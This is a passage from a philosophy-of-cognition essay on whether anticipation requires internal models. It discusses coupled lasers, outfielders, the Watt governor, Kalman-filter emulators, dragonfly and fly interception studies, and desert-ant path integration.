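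The new theory also addresses the case of the robot. A system must solve these problems with the same sort of transformation that brains use, so a robot vacuum cleaner does not qualify just because one can describe it as locating itself and mapping a room. Klein and Barron say that the transformation is still unknown, so it is hard to see how anyone could yet test whether reaCog performs it.

Other recent work also treats the worm as a lower limit. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, consider behaviour in which an animal seems to weigh a reward against a risk of injury. Many researchers take this behaviour as a sign of pain in crabs and insects, but critics point out that *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs of this sort too, through a mechanism that is plausibly too simple for experience. The contrast with insects is also uncertain. Chittka,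 Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence on emotion, prediction, attention and sleep, and say that there can still be no formal certainty that insects are conscious.

The conclusions of this newer work do not depend on whether the worm can act on something absent. A worm that remembered the way to a vanished patch of food would still fail Klein and Barron's 2025 test if its hunger and fear merely competed for control.

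## Coupled lasers and ball catchers that anticipate without a model

Bacteria that prepare for low oxygen give one fixed response to one cue. A baseball outfielder catching a high ball far from the batter anticipates much more precisely. The ball may stay up for four or five seconds, and the outfielder has to reach the place where it comes down at about the same time as the ball. This seems to require the outfielder's brain to work out where that place is.

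*On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) compares two ways an outfielder could catch a ball. In the first, the outfielder's brain predicts where and when the ball will land from its early movement, much as Craik's engineer makes predictions about a bridge, and the outfielder then runs to that spot.

The second way does not require such an answer. The outfielder watches the ball and runs so that its image rises at a constant speed on an imaginary upright sheet of glass that moves along in front of the outfielder's eye. The height of the image on the glass is proportional to h/d, where h is the ball's height above the eye and d is its horizontal distance from the outfielder. An image that slows down as it climbs means the outfielder is too far back and should run forward, while one that speeds up means the outfielder is too far forward and should run back.

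A steady rise means that h/d = ct, where t is the time since the hit and c is a constant. Rearranged, this gives

d = h/(ct)

When the ball comes down to eye level, h is zero, so d is also zero and the ball has reached the outfielder. The proof requires that the outfielder can run fast enough to keep the image rising steadily, but it does not depend on the shape of the ball's path. The method therefore still works if a gust blows the ball off course, whereas a landing point calculated before the gust would be wrong.

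If air resistance is ignored and gravity is taken as 10 metres per second squared, a ball hit at 20 metres per second upwards and 15 forwards lands after 4 seconds, 60 metres from the batter. An outfielder starts 80 metres from the batter and runs in at 5 metres per second. After one, two and three seconds, the ball is 15, 20 and 15 metres high and 60, 40 and 20 metres away horizontally. The ratio of height to distance, h/d, is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the ball's image rises steadily. After four seconds the outfielder is 60 metres from the batter, where the ball lands, without having used that distance to guide the run.

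This version suits a ball hit roughly straight at the outfielder. For balls hit to one side, a rival proposal is that outfielders run so that the ball's image traces a straight line. On both proposals, the outfielder gets to the right place by continually adjusting to what is in view.

Stepp and Turvey also deny that the outfielder uses the steady image to *represent* being on course. They argue that representation goes in only one direction, whereas a steady image and a correct run each imply the other. This isn't convincing, because a full tank and a good fuel gauge reading "full" also imply each other, and the gauge still represents the tank. A better reason to deny that the method uses a stand-in for the landing place is that the image is a present stimulus, and nothing else in the method concerns where the ball will land.

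### Weak and strong anticipation

Stepp and Turvey take their main distinction from Daniel Dubois, who works on the mathematics of anticipation. Weak anticipation uses a model of the target to predict what it will do, as the outfielder who calculates does. Strong anticipation arises from lawful coupling to the target, without a model, as with the outfielder who watches the image. "Strong" does not mean more accurate or further ahead.

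Before Dubois, the usual definition came from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who required an anticipatory system to contain a predictive model of itself or its environment. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, objects that this would credit very simple animals with models. His example is a greylag goose, which rolls a stray egg back to its nest with its bill and, if someone removes the egg halfway, carries on until its bill reaches the nest. Riegler calls this strong anticipation too, and attributes it to the way the animal's organisation channels its behaviour along a fixed path. But the goose is no longer coupled to the egg once the egg is gone, so he uses the term more broadly than Stepp and Turvey do.

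Stepp and Turvey's use of "anticipation" is narrow in another way. For them, one thing anticipates another if it continually stays ahead of it, as one dancer might keep half a beat ahead of another. They set aside cases like a person leaving an umbrella by the door because it may rain tomorrow. This is a reasonable way to make the subject precise, but a squirrel storing nuts is more like the person with the umbrella than like the dancer.

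### A laser that runs ahead of another

Stepp and Turvey's main example is a pair of lasers. Some of the light from the first laser, the transmitter, travels round a loop and re-enters it after a delay τ. This feedback can make its brightness vary chaotically, so that tiny differences now lead to large ones later. Some of the transmitter's light also enters a second laser, the receiver, almost at once. No light goes from the receiver to the transmitter. If x is the state of the transmitter and y the state of the receiver, then

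dx/dt = −a x(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −a y(t) − b sin x(t)

where a is a positive number that sets how quickly each state dies away without input, and b is the strength of the input. The equations differ only in that the transmitter responds to its own state a time τ ago, while the receiver responds to the transmitter's state now.

The first equation holds at every moment, so it also holds a time τ from now. Replacing t by t + τ gives

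dx(t + τ)/dt = −a x(t + τ) − b sin x(t)

This is the receiver's equation with x(t + τ) in place of y(t). Therefore y(t) = x(t + τ) is a solution, in which the receiver does now what the transmitter will do after a time τ.

The receiver might start somewhere else, so one also has to check that it settles into this solution. Let e(t) = y(t) − x(t + τ) be its error. When we subtract one equation from the other, the sine terms cancel and leave

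de/dt = −a e,  so  e(t) = e(0) exp(−at)

Suppose a is 1 per second, τ is 2 seconds and the receiver starts with an error of 8. After 3 seconds the error is 8 × exp(−3), or about 0.4, and after 6 seconds it is about 0.02. From then on the receiver almost exactly matches what the transmitter will do two seconds later. The error doesn't depend on b, the strength of the feedback, so it shrinks at the same rate however wildly the transmitter behaves. Physicists built such a pair in 2001, and measurements that Stepp and Turvey reproduce show the receiver's brightness rising and falling ahead of the transmitter's.

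The receiver can anticipate the transmitter because the transmitter's present state affects the receiver immediately but affects the transmitter itself only after the delay. Similarly, if a manager posted herself instructions for the day after tomorrow and gave an assistant a copy on the way to the postbox, the assistant could act on them two days before she did. The transmitter's present state and the light already in its loop fix what it will do over the next two seconds, so the receiver anticipates it without foreseeing anything the transmitter has yet to send.

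Stepp and Turvey's second kind of system is harder to explain away. Here the driving system has no delay, and the driven one contains a delayed copy of its own state:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k(x(t) − y(t − τ))

The function f describes how each system behaves alone, and k is the strength of the coupling. If y(t) = x(t + τ), then y(t − τ) = x(t), the bracket is zero, and the driven system follows f, a time τ ahead of the driving system. No signal is in transit this time, so the driven system's own dynamics have to produce the lead. Whether it settles into this solution depends on k and τ. The coupling corrects a mismatch in the driven system's past state by changing its present one. This works only while the two states are closely related, so the anticipation fails if the delay is too long.

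### Body clocks, learning and movement

Daily rhythms are hard to explain as anticipation by coupling, because they can continue in constant light or darkness. In people, body temperature and the hormone cortisol start to rise some hours before waking, with cortisol rising earlier and faster. An internal model of the day would explain both this timing and why it persists without cues from daylight.

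Stepp and Turvey reproduce these features with coupled oscillators of the second kind. Several driven systems with different delays run ahead of one driver by different amounts, as temperature and cortisol run ahead of the morning. If they switch a driven system to a new driver, it adjusts gradually, much as a traveller gets over jet lag. If they cut the coupling, it keeps to the old rhythm for a while and then drifts. They point out that many real rhythms also fade in constant conditions, and that in chickens under constant red light the rhythms of heart rate, activity and body temperature lose their synchrony.

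The simulations show that persistence without input does not require a separate calculation of the time, but they don't rule out an internal state that stands in for the day. Once the coupling is cut, the driven system runs offline, and an animal that times its meals by such an oscillator is using an internal state in place of daylight. A defender of representation could accept all the simulation results and say they describe how the stand-in works.

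Stepp and Turvey's argument about learning is more tentative. An animal that has often met a cue just before getting cold begins to shiver at the cue, before its temperature falls. In a model by the physiologist Barry Dworkin, each trial strengthens the response at a given moment in proportion to the disturbance that remained uncorrected shortly afterwards, so the response comes earlier over many trials. Stepp and Turvey rearrange his equations and find a term that compares an outside disturbance with the animal's earlier response, like the coupling term in their second kind of system. But the earlier response comes from a previous trial, so the animal must have retained something between trials, which many psychologists would call an expectation.

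Signals from a limb reach the brain too late to guide a fast action. The usual proposed solution is a forward model, which predicts the limb's next state from its current state and the motor command. Stepp and Turvey propose that the delay itself could produce the anticipation, as it does in their oscillators, so the nervous system wouldn't have to store a detailed account of the limb. They call the benefits of this idea a promissory note, and they don't simulate a limb to show that it would work.

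### Van Gelder's governor and Keijzer's lion

The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already argued against internal representations in 1995, using the example of the Watt governor, whose spinning balls close a steam valve when an engine runs too fast. The engine's speed moves the governor's arms while the arms change the engine's speed. A different device might measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve, but the governor doesn't work in these separate steps. Van Gelder thought that equations for the mutual influence between arms and engine explained the governor better than talk of representations would, and he suggested that cognition might work in a similar way.

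The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed. The mathematics gives him some support. When the engine runs steadily,

cos ψ = g/(l n² ω²)

where ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, ω is the speed of the engine's flywheel, and n is the gear ratio. Each steady speed above a minimum therefore goes with exactly one angle, and the angle controls the valve. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) likewise argues that explanations of the governor acknowledge representational content without using the word, and suggests that people resist the idea mainly because the parts act on one another by force.

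Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, go further and write down a predictive model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor". From it they derive equations in which the governor appears to predict the angle of its own arms and act to reduce its prediction errors. They take this as a warning that virtually any system can be described this way, not as evidence that the governor has an internal model. The model may exist only in the observer's description. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) makes the point by distinguishing *being* a model of one's environment, as an observer might say of the governor, from *having* a model that one uses.

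In the most recent reply, *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) define computing as using a physical system to find the outcome of an abstract process. They argue that the user need not be a person; in their view, the steam engine uses the governor. They conclude that the governor computes, as all control systems do to some degree, and that cognitive scientists should choose a different counterexample. If they are right, van Gelder's governor cannot show that cognition works without computation. But their definition also covers every thermostat, so it does little to explain how a cat at a mouse-hole differs from one.

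The governor is a limited example of anticipation, whether or not Bechtel is right that its arms stand in for the engine's speed. The arms respond to the engine's current speed and drop if the spindle stops, so they would be standing in for something present.

Fred Keijzer, another philosopher, saw that anticipation was the real test of such ideas. Stepp and Turvey quote his suggestion, from 2001, that perhaps behaviour is "not anticipatory at all" and results from immediate couplings between organism and environment. But in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, Keijzer (1998) had already admitted that pure coupling "faces severe problems" with behaviour directed at distant things. He describes a simulated walker whose legs, nerve rhythms and surroundings adjust to one another. It can recover from a stumble but cannot head for a particular place. Steering by a signal from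 the goal would help only when there is such a signal, and a lion goes looking for prey before it has seen, heard or smelt any.

Keijzer responds by comparing behaviour with the growth of an embryo. Cells divide, move and die in response to local conditions, and they reliably produce a body with its parts in the right places, even after some disturbance. He suggests that slower and larger patterns in the nervous system might shape quick movements in a similar way, giving the lion's search a direction without any internal description of its goal. He later developed this proposal in a book that applies self-organisation to representation-hungry problems. The proposal is an outline of an explanation, and he concedes that, on a large enough scale, some of its elements could be interpreted as representations. If a slow pattern keeps a lion searching for prey that it cannot sense, it is hard to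 see why that pattern could not be a state with content about what to do.

### When the signal stops

Suppose the light to the laser receiver fails. At that moment the receiver is in the state the transmitter will reach two seconds later, so it has already anticipated those two seconds correctly. Without the light, its equation reduces to dy/dt = −ay. With a at 1 per second, its state shrinks to about 5 per cent of its former size in three seconds, whatever the transmitter does.

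The coupled lasers are a good counterexample to the claim that anticipating something requires a model of it, but this kind of coupling cannot explain how an antelope avoids a bush for ten minutes after a leopard goes behind it. The hidden, silent leopard sends the antelope no signal, so the antelope is in the same position as the receiver laser with its light cut off.

The outfielder copes better with an interruption in what they can see. In still air, once the ball's image is rising steadily, the right running speed hardly changes, so an outfielder who loses the ball in the floodlights can keep running at the same speed. Catching the ball after briefly losing sight of it is therefore poor evidence that the outfielder had worked out where it would land. The evidence would be stronger if an obstacle forced the outfielder to swerve while the ball was hidden, and the outfielder then corrected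 for the swerve.

When visual information is missing, people do sometimes seem to do more than continue their current movement. In *Visual anticipation of the future path*, Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) had 16 people drive a simulated winding course marked only by spots on the ground. A new spot normally appeared every second, two seconds' drive ahead, but about a fifth were missing. The drivers still moved their eyes to roughly where the missing spot should have been. They might have done this just by extending the curve they were on, but their gaze also spread more sideways when a spot was missing deeper into a bend. The bends were all equally long, and it was as if the drivers were becoming less sure that the bend would continue. Tuhkanen and colleagues conclude that the anticipation is consistent with some form of internal model. A slow oscillation locked to the bends might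 produce the same pattern, but it would have to keep track of the drivers' position in the bend while the relevant spot was missing.

Chemero and Eck, in *An Exploration of Representational Complexity Via Coupled Oscillator Systems*, studied how different oscillators behave when their input stops, and argue against defining representation by decoupling. In their view, Haugeland's phrase about features that are not always "reliably present" could mean three things. A system might sometimes misrepresent, or run briefly without input from something that is still there, as when the brain predicts the position of a moving arm, or think about things that are truly absent. They also compare four oscillators that could keep time with a beat:

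| Oscillator | While the beat continues | When the beat stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model neuron | Fires in time with it | Stops at once |
| Model neuron with a delay | Uses input from one cycle ago to match the present cycle | Has no new input to use |
| Pendulum, such as a child's swing | Slowly falls into step if the beat is near its natural rhythm | Continues, but drifts back to its natural rhythm |
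| Adaptive oscillator | Adjusts its timing and speed, and increasingly ignores sounds off the beat | Keeps the beat |

Chemero and Eck see these as steps on a scale from "dumb" to "fancy" coupling, with no point at which representation begins. The adaptive oscillator becomes able to do without the beat because its coupling to the beat is so elaborate. They admit that the oscillator is not biologically plausible, which weakens it as an account of how animals do this, but it still shows that coupling and independence are not simply opposites. Stepp and Turvey's driven oscillators belong with the swing, because they keep to a rhythm for a while after the coupling is cut and then drift.

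### Whether the receiver is a model

A defender of representation can also argue that the lasers do anticipate with a model, because the receiver is itself a model of the transmitter. It has the same dynamics and goes through the same changes sooner, which is much what Craik asked of a tide predictor. Stepp and Turvey answer that the coupling produces the anticipation and that the coupling term contains no model of either system. They are right about the term, but it is only part of the receiver. Their own simulations show that anticipation becomes less reliable when the two systems' parameters differ, so its success depends to some extent on the resemblance, as Gładziejewski requires. The resemblance need not be close, since they also get a simple oscillator to anticipate a chaotic one. But when the chaotic oscillator suddenly changes course, the simple one makes a large error, which Stepp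 and Turvey themselves compare to a wrong prediction.

Miłkowski excluded systems that run ahead only because of coupling, since nothing in them corrects mistakes. This reason fits the laser receiver, whose equation contains no comparison. It fits the second kind of system much less well, because the term k(x(t) − y(t − τ)) subtracts the earlier state that ran ahead from the input that has now arrived, and the system uses the difference to adjust what comes next. Described this way, the process is close to Miłkowski's own account of a mechanism that checks its predictions.

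Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, sets a stricter standard. He requires an internal model that can guide behaviour when the senses provide too little information, rather than a state that only varies with something outside. His example, which resembles the car with a groove inside it, is a robot that moves on a table without sensing the edge. Beneath its base is a piece of sandpaper cut to the shape of the table. The robot's wheels drag the paper along so that its position on the paper always matches its position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the end of the paper, an alarm rings and someone rescues the robot.

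The sandpaper is a model *for the robot* because the robot's alarm depends on it. Nothing in the laboratory depends on the laser receiver in this way. Information theory could measure how much the receiver's state reveals about the transmitter's future, but that would not give the state a use. Chemero and Eck prefer a definition, taken largely from Millikan, that requires a representation to have a use. It must stand between a part that produces it and a part that uses it, have the function of fitting the user's behaviour to some state of affairs, and belong to a family of related states, as Haugeland also required. By this definition, the receiver on its own represents nothing. If someone connected it to a shutter that had to close two seconds before each of the transmitter's flashes, its states could represent those flashes, even though the coupling and the equations would be the same.

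## Dragonflies that predict the path of prey in view

The laser receiver has a problem when its signal stops. An animal with its prey in full view has a milder version of this problem, because its signals always arrive late. Its eyes take time to turn light into nerve impulses, its brain to process them, and its muscles to contract. *Interception from a Dragonfly Neural Network Model* (Chance, 2020) puts this delay at roughly 50 milliseconds for a dragonfly. Prey crossing the dragonfly's view at, for example, 200 degrees per second moves 10 degrees in that time, so a dragonfly that turned its head to where the prey appeared to be would always be looking 10 degrees behind it.

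People face the same difficulty when they reach for a cup. In *Computational Thinkers*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, the philosopher Andy Clark writes that people need at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to use feedback from a moving arm. Yet they make many corrections in the first 70 milliseconds of a reach, as if they already had the feedback. Clark attributes this to the brain estimating what the arm is doing before signals from the arm can arrive.

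### From a forward model to an emulator

A forward model, which predicts the effects of a motor command, could supply such an estimate. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it can send a copy to the forward model, so the prediction is ready early. An inverse model works in the opposite direction, from a desired state to the command that would produce it. *What's Next* (Schilling and Cruse, 2012) explains that a system with both models can detect an error sooner than one that has to wait for feedback from the limb.

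In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) builds his emulator, or forward model, into a Kalman filter, an engineering method for estimating a system's state from unreliable measurements. He compares it to navigation on a ship. The navigators work out where the ship should be from its last position, engine speed and rudder angle. They then take bearings on landmarks and shift their estimate towards the position indicated by the bearings. They shift it only a little if the bearings are poor and the water is calm, but most of the way if the bearings are good and the currents are strong.

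For a single quantity, such as the angle of an animal's head, the two steps are

prediction = last estimate + expected effect of the command

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − prediction)

where K, the Kalman gain, is a number between 0 and 1. In this simple case K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the errors in the prediction and R is the variance of the errors in the senses. Suppose the last estimate was 10 degrees and the brain commands a turn of 6 degrees. The prediction is 16 degrees, but the senses indicate 20. If P is 1 and R is 3, K is 0.25, and the new estimate is 16 + 0.25 × 4, or 17 degrees. After another command to turn 6 degrees, the prediction is 23. If the senses now indicate 21 and K is unchanged, the estimate becomes 22.5.

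The example leaves out the delay. If a reading arrives late, the system has to compare it with the prediction for when the reading was taken, then carry the correction forward to the present. Meanwhile, the controller can act on the prediction.

Grush cites an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan as evidence that people do something like this. People moved one hand without seeing it and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone. The error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer movements. A Kalman filter explains this pattern. Early in the movement, the estimate rests almost entirely on predictions, so a small bias builds up. After about a second, feedback begins to correct it. Wolpert and his colleagues argued that neither prediction alone nor feedback alone could produce both the rise and the fall.

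To run the emulator offline, the brain must set K to zero. The second step then changes nothing, so the estimate in the example goes from 10 to 16, 22 and 28 degrees whatever the sensory input. Grush thinks this happens when a diver rehearses a somersault in her head without moving her muscles. Clark's slides describe a robot, designed by a researcher named Mel, that did something similar with vision. As it moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes, a network learned to predict its next view from its present view and its motor command. When its visual input was blocked and its walking switched off, the robot could use the same network to generate a series of views as if it were walking round an object.

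### Motion capture in a dragonfly arena

Researchers had long thought that dragonflies catch prey with a simple reaction, holding it at a constant angle as they close in. In *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly*, Anthony Leonardo pointed out that nobody had yet measured the position of a dragonfly's head in three dimensions during flight. Matteo Mischiati, Leonardo and their colleagues then measured it and published the results in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering* (*Nature*, December 2014).

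Dragonflies usually refuse to hunt in artificial surroundings, so researchers built an indoor arena with natural backdrops and light as bright as a sunny day, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*. They put reflective markers on the dragonflies and filmed them with high-speed cameras as they chased either a fruit fly or a bead that the researchers moved on a wire. The researchers used the orientation of the dragonfly's head and the position of the prey to calculate how the prey's image moved across the dragonfly's eyes.

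Most of the dragonflies' manoeuvres did not follow any change in the prey's motion. While the prey flew straight, a dragonfly would turn to line its body up with the prey's flight path and approach from below. These turns would have swung the prey's image across its eyes, but the dragonfly turned its head the other way, which kept the image near the zone of sharpest vision. In an earlier conference abstract, *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, Mischiati, Lin and colleagues reported that the image typically drifted by 5 degrees relative to the head, compared with 13 degrees relative to the body.

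The case for internal models depends mainly on timing. The head moved almost exactly in step with the motions that would have made the image drift, whereas a response to the drift itself would have started after the drift began. The team inferred that dragonflies predict how their own movement and the prey's will shift the image, and move their heads to compensate. Leonardo told HHMI, the medical institute that ran the laboratory, that this leaves vision free to detect the unexpected. The image stays still as long as the prediction is right, so any drift means that the prey has done something new.

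The timing rules out a purely visual reaction, but a sense faster than vision could produce the same timing. The largest disturbance to the dragonfly's gaze came from its own body, which rocks with each wingbeat, and the conference abstract attributes the head's compensation to "a predictive or proprioceptive driving mechanism". A proprioceptive mechanism would sense the body's rotation directly and turn the head the opposite way, without predicting anything. It could not by itself make the head follow moving prey, but the head could stay on a steadily moving bead by continuing to turn at the speed that had last kept the bead centred.

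The turns that dragonflies make while the prey flies straight are also weaker evidence of prediction than they first seem, although they do rule out a rule that responds only to changes in the prey's course. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes the dragonfly as trying to keep the prey directly overhead, its body in line with the prey's flight, and its gaze on the prey. A dragonfly that has just taken off seldom meets all of these conditions, so a feedback rule that corrected any departure from them would make it turn even if the prey never did.

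### Two small flies with a simple rule

In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a simple rule could explain how insects much smaller than dragonflies catch prey in the air. They studied the robber fly *Holcocephala fusca*, which is 6 millimetres long and hunts against the open sky, and the killer fly *Coenosia attenuata*, which is 4 millimetres long and hunts among foliage.

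Most modern missiles use the same rule, proportional navigation. It concerns the line of sight, an imaginary line from the hunter to its target. If this line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two are going to collide. If it rotates, the hunter turns the same way, in proportion:

dγ(t)/dt = N × dλ(t − δ)/dt

Here γ is the hunter's direction of motion, λ is the direction of its line of sight to the target, δ is the delay, and N is a constant. If N is 3 and the line of sight rotates at 10 degrees per second, the hunter turns at 30 degrees per second after the delay. Like the outfielder who watches the ball's image, the hunter doesn't need to know the target's size, speed or distance, or where the two will meet.

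Fabian and his colleagues filmed the flies at 1,000 frames per second as they chased beads on a fishing line. To make targets move erratically, the researchers dangled a bead from a stick in front of the robber flies and released fruit flies near the killer flies. When robber flies chased the dangled beads, the rotation of the line of sight accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in how fast they turned. The angle between their heading and the prey, which would matter if they were flying straight at it, accounted for 1 per cent. For killer flies chasing fruit flies, the figures were 57 and 4 per cent. Simulated flies that followed the rule stayed within 4 to 9 millimetres of the real paths on average.

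The robber fly's N was about 3 and its delay 28 milliseconds, while the killer fly's N was about 1.5 and its delay 18 milliseconds. Killer flies attack from much closer, so their line of sight to a steadily moving bead rotated at about 334 degrees per second, ten times as fast as the robber flies'. Even with the shorter delay, a killer fly was responding to a direction about 6 degrees out of date, compared with about 1 degree for a robber fly. Simulated killer flies given the robber fly's settings overcorrected and took much longer routes. An animal can evidently deal with delay by reacting less strongly, without estimating its prey's current direction.

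Fabian and colleagues conclude that an animal using a steering rule called proportional navigation can intercept prey on a nearly optimal course without predicting the prey's path. They analysed only successful attacks and left out the first fifth and the last centimetre of each, but the rule fits the rest of the flight well. The flies were too small for the researchers to measure their head movements, which matters because the rule requires the rotation of the line of sight relative to the outside world. A fly therefore has to allow for its own turning, which it might do by predicting the effects of its turns or by sensing them. The researchers say that proportional navigation is compatible with internal models that keep the fly's gaze on its prey.

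The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fabian and colleagues explain the flight paths of two species of fly, whereas the best evidence from Mischiati's team concerns how a dragonfly moves its head. A dragonfly could use a forward model to keep its gaze steady and a feedback rule to steer. It is hard to tell from its flight path which feedback rule that would be. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a 2016 review, reports that hundreds of recorded chases fit proportional navigation no better than they fit several other strategies. *Strategies of dragonfly interception* (Chance, 2019) notes that dragonflies hold the line of sight steady only briefly, just before capture.

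The dragonfly may not be unusual in combining prediction with feedback. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* found that its results best fit the hypothesis that fish separately forecast their own motion and the prey's. Evidence that an animal predicts its own motion therefore does not by itself show that it predicts the prey's.

### Whether an emulator is decoupled

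In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Clark and Grush argued that an emulator is a minimal case of robust representation. Its states stand in for the state of the arm before feedback is available, and the brain uses them to control the arm, though the emulator contains nothing like a sentence or a picture. Its correction step also seems to detect errors as Miłkowski requires.

Critics have focused on whether such a state is decoupled, one of several conditions that Gładziejewski and others set for representation. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, argues that it is not. To predict the next moment of a reach, the emulator needs a copy of the current command and the feedback that has just come in. Its prediction precedes the next feedback but depends on the last, so it remains part of the ongoing process of perceiving and acting. Gallagher quotes Clark and Grush's admission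 that in basic motor control the emulator's states are "not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input".

The blog post *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011) quotes definitions from a book by Anthony Chemero that make the disagreement more precise. A representation is in constant causal contact with its target if, whenever the representation is present, the target is causing it. It is decouplable if it can sometimes function without such contact. The target is absent if it has no local causal effects while the representation is present.

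By these definitions, whether the emulator is decouplable in Chemero's sense depends on what its target is. If the target is the arm, it is never absent during a reach, because the arm keeps sending signals. If the target is the arm's current position, no signal about it has reached the brain yet, so it cannot be causing the estimate. The second description fits what the controller needs, and it makes the emulator decouplable. But it also makes decoupling very easy to achieve. The laser receiver is in a state that the transmitter has not yet reached, so its target cannot be causing that state either. If the emulator is a representation and the receiver is not, the difference must come from how the brain uses and corrects the emulator's states.

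Chemero also objected that researchers designed emulators to explain how a brain keeps track of parts of its own body, which leaves open how a state could come to be about the environment. Grush extends his theory to the environment, but the objection is still relevant to the dragonfly. A model that predicted the prey's motion would be about something outside the body, yet the evidence is strongest for the dragonfly compensating for its own rocking and turning.

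Some philosophers would accept an emulator as a representation even if it could never run offline. Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, denies that the minimal representations that guide action must be decouplable, though he admits that the relation between decouplability and representation "seems to get murkier every time I think about it". Mark Rowlands holds that the only decoupling one can reasonably demand is the capacity to be wrong, as when a cricketer loses track of the ball and points their fingers up when they should point down. Gallagher replies that a person who imagines catching a ball is decoupled from any real catch without being wrong about one. He is right that error and offline use are different, but it does not follow that a representation must be capable of both.

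Clark allows in his slides that a forward model might always run just ahead of action and never offline. He says that one would then need a reason to think that its states stand in for something rather than merely carry information about it. He thinks the more interesting division is between creatures that can run such models offline and those that cannot. William Bechtel, in teaching slides at UC San Diego, finds representations in any control system and accepts that this makes them nearly ubiquitous. The equations do not settle the matter, since a brain could contain an emulator without any means of setting K to zero.

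One can also ask whether calling these states representations helps to explain anything. In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000) gives reason to think that cognitive systems do contain representations, but thinks that explanations of those systems might not need the notion. An emulator, for example, is a dynamical system that could be described entirely by its equations. Clark answers that knowing that one unit in a network stands for the angle of the elbow explains why the unit has the connections it has, and helps to identify other circuits that could do the same job. This is a good reason to use the term when researchers know what the units stand for, but they cannot learn that from a dragonfly's head movements alone.

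### Hiding the prey

Hiding the prey in the middle of a chase, for example by passing the bead behind a narrow screen, would distinguish between several of these possibilities. If the head moves only to correct the drift of the prey's image, it should stop when the image disappears. If a reflex counteracts the body's rotation, the head should keep pointing in one direction however the body turns. If the dragonfly has a model of the prey's motion, its gaze should follow the bead's hidden path and reach the far edge of the screen as the bead emerges.

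A head that merely kept turning at its last speed might also reach the far edge of the screen when the bead did. A puff of air that turned the dragonfly's body while the bead was hidden would throw such a head off course, but not a head controlled by a model of both body and prey. A reflex combined with a stored speed could still succeed. But the dragonfly would then be storing an estimate of the prey's motion and using it to aim its gaze at something it could not see, and it is hard to say what more a simple model would do. If the bead stopped behind the screen, that estimate would be wrong, and the gaze should reach the far edge even though the bead was not there.

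A robber fly's flight path would be informative only if the experimenter hid the prey before the fly was on a collision course. After that, the fly could intercept steadily moving prey by holding its course, so success after a brief interruption would be little evidence of prediction. If the line of sight is still rotating when the prey disappears, a fly using proportional navigation, which means turning in proportion to that rotation, should stop turning about 28 milliseconds later unless it retains the last rate of rotation.

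Experiments on other species suggest what more elaborate prediction would look like. Schilling and Cruse cite work by Strauss and Pichler suggesting that when a steadily moving pattern goes behind a screen, a fruit fly expects it to reappear on the other side. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that human pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen their target turn, and sometimes when it did not turn at all. Extending the target's current motion in a straight line cannot explain these changes of direction. A comparable test for a dragonfly would use a bead that always swerved behind a screen, to find out whether the dragonfly's gaze came to anticipate the swerve.

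The result would be harder to interpret if the dragonfly gave up as soon as the bead disappeared. Lin and Leonardo found that losing fixation on the prey is associated with abandoning the flight, and a dragonfly might abandon a chase because it has no estimate of where the prey is or because its estimate has become too uncertain to be worth following. The bead would also have to stay out of sight for well over 50 milliseconds, since dragonflies cope with a delay of about that length even when their prey is in full view.

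## Desert ants and fruit flies that keep track of an unseen direction

A desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* cannot see its nest for almost all of a foraging trip. The nest entrance is an inconspicuous hole, and one species lives on Tunisian salt pans with almost no landmarks. The ant may wander more than a hundred metres looking for arthropods killed by the heat. When it finds one, it runs straight home. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, stress that the ant does not retrace its winding outward path and needs no landmarks to get back.

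### A running sum of steps

The ant manages this by path integration, the adding up of its own movements that probably also guided the frightened mice. Each step has a length and a direction. If step i has length sᵢ and points at an angle θᵢ from east, the ant's position relative to the nest is

x = Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ  and  y = Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ

and its home vector, the direction and distance back to the nest, is (−x, −y).

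Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its nest is now 50 metres away to the south-west. An ant that had zigzagged to the same spot would have the same home vector. According to Wehner and his colleagues, the ant keeps a running total of its movements and does not store the details of its route.

Suppose an experimenter picks the ant up, carries it 20 metres east and puts it down. The ant has taken no steps, so its total has not changed. It runs 50 metres south-west, ends up 20 metres east of the nest, and searches there. Wehner and colleagues report that real ants moved in this way run parallel to the course they would have taken, for the same distance, and then search around the place where the nest would have been.

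This mistake suggests that the ant has a state that can be wrong. An ant guided by the smell or sight of the nest would have gone to the nest, and one that was merely agitated would have gone in no particular direction. Instead, the error matches the displacement in size and direction, so the experimenter can choose in advance where the ant will mistakenly go. We would expect this if the ant had a state with the content that the nest is 50 metres to the south-west, and if that state guided it in the same way before and after the move, although the content was true only before. It was hard to say what would count as a mistake in the case of the bacterium's methyl groups.

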